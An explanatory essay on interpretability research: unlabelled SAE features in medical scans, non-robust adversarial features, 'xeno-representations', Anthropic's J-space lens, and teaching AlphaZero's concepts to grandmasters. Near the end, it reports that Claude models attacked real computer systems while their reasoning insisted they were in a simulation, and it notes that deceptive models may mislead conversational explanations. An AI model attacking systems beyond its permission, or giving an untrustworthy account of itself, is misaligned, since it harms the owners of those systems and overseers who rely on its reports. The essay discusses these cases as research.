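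Holland and colleagues favour the second reading, saying that reports did not consistently document nearly half of the image features. The test alone can't support this reading, because it gives the same result under both. They also acknowledge that some features seemed to combine several distinct findings. The 52.5% may not apply to other image networks. Merlin, the network that processed the scans, learned from scans paired with reports and diagnosis codes, which probably made its features easier to describe in a radiologist's terms. Neither percentage covers the roughly 3,900 features that nobody tried to label.

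### What radiologists recognised

One feature that failed the labelling test, I76, predicted later sepsis and bacterial pneumonia. In scans that activated it, radiologists saw severely distended, fluid-filled loops of bowel. This finding is visible and medically familiar, but the labelling failed because the reports did not mention it consistently. Earlier research had linked bowel obstruction to the spread of bacteria from the gut, which makes the association with infection plausible.

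Holland and colleagues report that radiologists identified a meaning for many of the image features that the program could not label, but the paper describes only I76 in detail. The radiologists examined this feature because of its known links to disease, and they looked at scans selected using the feature. A forward simulation test on new scans would be stricter.

Later diagnoses can be used to test a feature without relying on its label. The researchers found 4,463 associations between features and later diagnoses at the first hospital, then looked for them in other patients without retraining. About 69% reappeared in new patients at the same hospital and 74% at a second one. At the Mayo Clinic, in another state, about 55% of the associations from reports and scans reappeared. A feature that was only noise would be unlikely to predict the same diseases in several groups of patients.

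Diagnosis codes are an imperfect ground truth. A report feature labelled as metastatic disease had 32 associations at the first hospital, and 26 held at the second. None held at the Mayo Clinic, which the researchers attribute to differences in how hospitals record diagnoses. An association can also come from a related condition. A feature for ascites, or fluid in the abdomen, predicted ten liver diagnoses, but only one association remained after adjustment for other findings, including cirrhosis, which can cause the fluid.

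For each of 21 diagnoses, the team built a predictive model from markers in the published literature, then added ten of Glyph's features. In patients not used to build the models, adding the features raised the average AUC from 0.749 to 0.774, though there was no significant gain for dementia.

I87, the image feature with the most associations, still has no satisfactory explanation. It predicted 96 of the 141 diagnoses, and 76–97% of these associations reappeared in each of the other groups of patients. It often occurs in people who have had their gallbladder removed, but many of its associations persisted when the researchers accounted for this and several liver conditions. They also covered parts of 15 patients' scans and found that the feature depended mainly on the liver, the spleen, nearby veins and the first part of the small intestine. Holland and colleagues suggest that Merlin may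 have learned a sign of disease that doctors have not yet recognised. The feature could also be a mixture of known findings that the SAE failed to separate, and knowing which parts of the scan the feature depends on is not enough to decide between the two explanations.

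## Does interpretability need features that humans can understand?

The image feature I87 predicts disease in several groups of patients, yet nobody can say what it represents. If networks have many features like this, most interpretability methods may be overlooking them. The argument for this has three steps:

1. Networks use some distinctions for which people have no concept.
2. Most interpretability methods start from human concepts, or count as successful only when people recognise the result.
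3. The successes of these methods are therefore poor evidence about the rest of the network.

When people have no concept for a feature, they may not have formed one yet, or they may never be able to. In the first case, researchers need better ways to discover and teach concepts, but in the second, any explanation in human terms would be incomplete.

### Patterns that people cannot see

Adversarial examples are some of the best evidence that networks use unfamiliar distinctions. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that tiny changes to an input fool classifiers because classifiers rely on real patterns in the data that people don't notice.

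Their definitions use a task with two labels, y = 1 and y = −1. A feature f is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero, so it tends to agree with the label. It is robust if it remains useful after an adversary makes the most damaging small change to every image. A non-robust feature is useful on the original images but not after these changes.

Suppose each image has two pixels and a label y, which is either 1 or −1. The first pixel equals y in 90% of images and −y in the rest, while the second is always 0.01y. The first pixel's average agreement with the label is 0.8. The second, multiplied by 100 to put it on the same scale, has an agreement of 1. If an adversary can change each pixel by 0.02, the first pixel's agreement falls only to 0.78, but the second's falls to −1. A classifier trained only for accuracy will rely on the second pixel, because its sign always matches the label's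 on unaltered images.

To find out whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. They assigned each training image a new category, either at random or by a fixed rule, such as turning every cat into a dog. They altered the image very slightly until an ordinary classifier put it in the new category, and changed its label to match. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled. They then trained new classifiers on it and tested them on unaltered photographs with the correct labels. They repeated the experiment on a version of ImageNet with fewer, broader categories.

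| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The result for the fixed rule is especially strong evidence, because a classifier that relied on the visible content of the training images would have learned, for example, to call every cat a dog, and would have failed the test. These classifiers must have learned from the slight alterations, and what they learned also held for ordinary photographs. With random labels, a little visible information may have leaked through, as Goh pointed out in a response to the study.

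The researchers also trained five network designs on the altered images. The designs that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by adversarial examples made for the original network. This suggests that separately trained networks learn similar patterns that people cannot see. Agreement between networks, such as Gröger and colleagues measured, therefore does not guarantee that people would recognise what the networks share.

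Some adversarial examples exploit no useful pattern. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) confirms that networks can learn from non-robust features alone, but separates the examples that use such features from "adversarial bugs", which do not. Ilyas and colleagues had acknowledged that such bugs could exist, citing examples that Nakkiran constructed.

Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as models rely on non-robust features, explanations cannot be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. They criticise the constraints that make generated images readable, because these can hide patterns the network uses. They propose building human preferences into training instead. They made training images that contained mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network, and ordinary training on these images produced a much more robust classifier. This approach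 can reduce accuracy, because it discourages the network from using patterns that predict the label.

Their conclusion about explanations goes further than their experiment supports. A pattern can be invisible in a photograph and still be easy to describe. The two-pixel unit in the discussion of feature visualisation responded mainly to fine contrast, which viewers would struggle to see in a full-sized image but can understand from a single sentence. Some non-robust features may be just as simple once researchers display them in another form. The experiment did not isolate individual features, so it can't show how many of them are this simple.

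### More properties than descriptions

*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) defines a xeno-representation as a distinction that a language model represents and uses, but for which people have no adequate concept. If M is the set of distinctions that a model uses and H is the set that people can interpret, the xeno-representations are the members of M that are not in H.

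They support the idea with an argument about the sizes of infinite sets. A property of a network's internal state, such as "the model is representing Paris", corresponds to the subset of possible states in which it holds. Any description in words, mathematics or code is a finite string of symbols, and all such strings can be put in a numbered list. If there are infinitely many possible states, Cantor's theorem implies that their subsets can't all be listed, so some properties have no finite description.

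Real networks have a finite number of states, so every property has a description, but most of the descriptions are extremely long. Ten on-off neurons have 1,024 possible states and 2¹⁰²⁴ (about 10³⁰⁸) possible properties. Specifying an arbitrary property requires stating whether each of the 1,024 states has it.

However, a trained network doesn't use arbitrary properties. A later neuron that takes those ten as input has ten weights and an offset, so eleven numbers fully describe the distinction it makes. Computers store weights with limited precision, so a network's weights and code are a finite description of everything it computes. Every property the network uses therefore has a description, even if there are vastly more properties than descriptions. Similarly, every number a computer has ever printed has a finite description, although almost all real numbers have none.

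A finite description doesn't guarantee understanding either, since few people could learn anything by reading billions of weights. Interpretability depends on whether the distinctions a model uses have descriptions short and meaningful enough for people to apply, and counting properties can't settle that. Pierucci and colleagues accept that most possible properties are not representations, and they treat whether xeno-representations exist in trained models as an empirical question.

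All the xeno-representations in their paper are hypothetical. One makes words far apart in a text more likely to share a feature of spelling, which is odd but easy to describe. Another tracks a relationship among clause depth, token position, punctuation and sequence length that matches no category in grammar. An example further from human concepts is a set of internal states that the model treats as interchangeable, although nobody can find what they have in common.

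Pierucci and colleagues also ask why interpretability research keeps finding familiar concepts if models could contain so many others. They compare this to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has found signs of alien life in such a large universe, and suggest that researchers find familiar concepts because they look for them. They also accept another likely reason, that language models learn mostly from human writing.

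Chess offers a partial test, because DeepMind's AlphaZero learned the game without seeing any human play. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found many strong correspondences between AlphaZero's representations and human chess concepts. Human concepts can therefore emerge without human examples, presumably because they help a player to win. But searching for human concepts can't show what share of AlphaZero's representations they make up.

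### What a model is ready to say

In July 2026 Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which studies the part of a model's activity that is positioned to affect what it says. Its method, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change to an activation in one layer would change the final layer, at the same position in the text and at later ones. The researchers average this effect over 1,000 prompts:

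J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Multiplying J by the weights that turn the final layer into token scores gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Moving an activation along the direction for "lemon" makes the model more likely, on average, to produce "lemon" now or later. The J-space consists of all activations that are sums of positive multiples of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. The lens resembles an SAE whose dictionary entries are already labelled with tokens.

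The J-space part never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in a layer's activations, but it had a large effect on what the model reported. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. The researchers computed a direction for each item and split it into a part inside the J-space, which typically held 6–7% of the direction's variance, and a part outside it. They scaled both parts to the same size and used each in turn to replace the model's chosen item with another, such as soccer with rugby. The new item entered the model's five most likely words in 59% of trials using the part inside the J-space, compared with 5% using the part outside.

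The other 90% or more of the activity, which lies outside the J-space, can include concepts that people have words for, even ones as familiar as tense. Most of the direction for "soccer" lies outside the J-space. In another test, the model read a passage set in the past. "Past" appeared in the lens's readings when the model had to say when the events took place, but not when it had to predict the next word, although its predictions matched the tense. The basic lens also covers only concepts that correspond to a single token.

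Anthropic reports that with the J-space blocked, Claude could still hold an ordinary conversation but lost its "higher-order cognitive functions". Much of what a model does evidently relies on activity that it isn't about to put into words. This supports a narrower version of the argument, that a method that reads only what the model is ready to say will miss most of its activity, whether or not that activity is alien.

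### Where each method needs a human concept

The argument's second step is easier to assess, because the dependence on human concepts is part of how each method works.

| Method | What it can do without a human concept | Where it needs one |
|---|---|---|
| Probes and concept vectors | Nothing | To label or contrast the examples at the start |
| Network Dissection | Nothing | To supply the list of concepts at the start |
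| Feature visualisation, top-activating examples | Generate or find inputs | To recognise what the inputs show |
| SAEs with labels | Find directions | To label the directions and test the labels |
| Natural language autoencoders | Score how well text rebuilds an activation | To write the initial summaries and read the resulting text |
| Ablation and steering | Measure the effect of a change | To say what was changed |
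| Anomaly detection | Flag an unusual activation | To say what is unusual and whether it matters |

The argument applies best to methods that start from labels. If a researcher builds probes for 50 concepts and 45 of them work, the 90% success rate covers only the concepts the researcher chose. It would be the same whether the network had 100 features or 100,000.

An SAE's directions come from the network's activity, so researchers can count how many features they fail to label. Holland and colleagues reported that nearly half of the image features they tested had no adequate description. Such a count is evidence about the rest of the network if researchers publish their failures along with their best examples. But it doesn't measure how many distinctions lie beyond human concepts, because an unlabelled feature may be noise or something familiar that the test missed. The same is true of a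 protein feature that matches no annotation.

Labelled features are also limited evidence. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that an SAE's directions may not be the only sparse set that reconstructs the activations, so another set might have produced different labels.

Anomaly detection needs no label for anything inside the network. Suppose two units each have an average activation of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and they usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of *r* = 0.9. The Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual a pair of activations is:

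d = √((a₁² − 2r·a₁a₂ + a₂²) / (1 − r²))

The pair (2, 2) has a distance of about 2.1, and (2, −2) has a distance of about 8.9. Neither 2 nor −2 is especially rare by itself, but the second pair breaks the usual pattern, so a program can flag it without anyone knowing what the units represent. But the cause could be an attack on the model or just a text in a rare language. Someone still has to find out which, or accept a system that treats both as suspicious.

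### Locating a feature before understanding it

Pierucci and colleagues reply to their own argument by separating identification from interpretation. Researchers have identified a representation when they can locate it reliably, reproduce its pattern of activity and change it with stable effects. They can do all this before they know what it means. In symbols, changing an internal variable Z from *z* to *z* + δ should change the distribution of some outcome Y:

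P(Y | do(Z = z + δ)) ≠ P(Y | do(Z = z))

Here "do" means that the researcher sets the value instead of waiting for an input that produces it. Researchers should compare the effect with that of random directions of the same size, since any large disturbance may change the output. They should also choose the representation and the outcome on one set of data and test them on another. Otherwise, a search over thousands of features and outcomes will turn up some striking effects by chance.

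Features can be useful even when people don't understand them, as work described earlier shows. Aparin and colleagues cut Whisper's false detections of speech by about 70% by steering against 100 features they had not named. I87's associations with disease reappeared in new patients even though its meaning was unknown.

In both cases, people had already defined the outcome. Pierucci and colleagues point out that the outcome need not be familiar. It could be the probability that the first and fifteenth words of a text both contain the letter "a". But somebody has to think of measuring it, because a feature that mainly affects something nobody measures will appear to do nothing.

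Joshi and colleagues describe a further limit, using refusal as an example. If changing an activation makes a model refuse a request, the intervention works under the tested conditions. This doesn't show that the researchers have found *the* mechanism for refusal, or that the intervention will work against a new method of bypassing the model's safety training. Identification alone doesn't provide an understanding of what a feature represents, which would help to predict when control will fail.

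Failure to find a label for a feature is also only provisional evidence that no human concept fits it. Pierucci and colleagues look for a structure that researchers can reproduce, that affects the model, and for which attempts at labelling give weak or unstable results. The dog-and-car unit could meet all three conditions, even though dogs and cars are familiar concepts. It is a fixed part of the network, later layers may use it, and its label could change from "dog" to "car" depending on the examples. A feature like I76 could also meet the conditions until a radiologist recognises the swollen bowel in the scans.

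### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

People may be able to learn concepts they lack. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tested this in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) using AlphaZero, which plays chess better than any human. They searched its activations for sparse directions that scored higher on the line of play it selected than on an inferior one, and they did not need to specify in advance what any direction meant.

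They then filtered the candidates. To test whether a concept could be taught, they trained another network on positions that illustrated it and checked whether that network chose better moves in new positions of the same kind. This removed 97.6% of the concepts. To test for novelty, they checked that a concept fitted the activations from AlphaZero's own games better than those from human games.

In the final experiment, four grandmasters solved puzzles based on the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

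| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four players improved, but each saw only 36 to 48 puzzles in total. If the phases were equally long, the percentages correspond to 12 or 16 puzzles per phase, and the players improved by five, three, two and one puzzles. Together they would have gone from 13 correct answers to 24 out of 52, a rise that chance alone would not easily produce. But the study had no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's solutions, so some of the improvement may have come from practice or from easier puzzles in the last phase. The researchers also describe a case in which the teaching failed.

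The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), concludes that machine-guided discovery and teaching is possible at the highest human level. The experiment is an encouraging demonstration because the players had to apply what they had learned to new positions. It is much weaker evidence about AlphaZero's concepts in general. The 97.6% that failed the filter may include meaningless directions, concepts the student network was too weak to learn, and concepts people could never learn. The study can't show how many belong to each group.

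Chess is also an unusually favourable setting, because AlphaZero's move provides a correct answer and grandmasters already have a rich vocabulary for describing the positions. Someone teaching I87 would have no reliable answer for each scan and no experts close to understanding it.

Joshi and colleagues give a reason to expect that some concepts will need new words. A new kind of intervention on a network may reveal structure that earlier methods could not detect and that nobody has named, just as only a magnet reveals the difference between a magnetised iron filing and an ordinary one that looks and weighs the same.

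### Models as teachers

The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves couldn't ask it questions. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose that language models should help people understand them through conversation. In this approach, called agentic interpretability, the model keeps track of what the user knows and finds confusing, and uses this to decide what to explain next, while the user learns more about how the model works.

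One paper describes a hypothetical chess tutor, a language model with AlphaZero's knowledge of chess that introduces a concept called "super_chess_37". The tutor might detect that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positions, then design puzzles just beyond the player's ability. The paper does not report an experiment with such a tutor. Related work by Hewitt and colleagues adds new words to a model's vocabulary for concepts that differ slightly from human ones, so that people and the model can discuss them.

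This approach assumes the model cooperates and its explanations are accurate. Kim and colleagues accept that the approach may miss important behaviour in a deceptive model, and prefer other methods for high-stakes safety work. They also suggest questioning a model while changing its activations, which could expose contradictions between its answers and its internal state.

An explanation can be wrong even if the model isn't trying to deceive anyone. Pierucci and colleagues discuss Anthropic's investigation of tests in which Claude models reached real computer systems after being told they were in a simulation. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite substantial evidence that it wasn't. Making the evidence clearer did not reliably stop the attacks. Anthropic warned against inferring the model's beliefs from its written reasoning alone.

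Explanations given in conversation are also hard to evaluate, because the user's replies shape them. Two people may have very different conversations about the same feature, which makes results hard to reproduce. Users may also wrongly believe that they have understood, as the confident but inaccurate answers about DINOv2's features showed. Researchers could check for this by ending the conversation with a forward simulation test. That would measure whether the user had learned something true about the model, but not what the model had left out of its explanation.

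### Explanations that a machine can check

A program could also verify an explanation, so that nobody needs to understand every step. Pierucci and colleagues give an example from mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. The solution came with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step of a proof. The Clay Mathematics Institute called the problem "apparently settled", though its formal evaluation was still under way. Pierucci and colleagues ask whether people will increasingly be able to verify results before they understand them.

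The same idea could apply to a small part of a network. Suppose a unit computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁), and the proposed explanation is that it measures the contrast between two pixels, |x₁ − x₂|. If x₁ is at least as large as x₂, the first term equals the contrast and the second is zero. If x₁ is smaller, the first term is zero and the second equals the contrast. These cases cover every image, so the explanation is exactly right. The theorem of Geirhos and colleagues doesn't rule out such a guarantee, because their viewer sees only two images and their activations, while the checker can read the weights.

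Larger networks are much harder to check this way. Each ReLU can be on or off, so a network with *n* of them has up to 2ⁿ cases, although many may be impossible. A checker may have to use approximate limits on a unit's response, which can be too loose to be useful.

Even a perfect checker can verify only a precise statement. "This unit never responds strongly to a picture without a dog" is easy to understand, but nobody has a formal definition that separates every picture with a dog from every picture without one. A statement about weights and pixel values avoids this problem, but people may not be able to tell what it implies about dogs. To connect the two, researchers would have to test the formal statement against photographs that people have labelled, so the explanation would still depend partly on human concepts.
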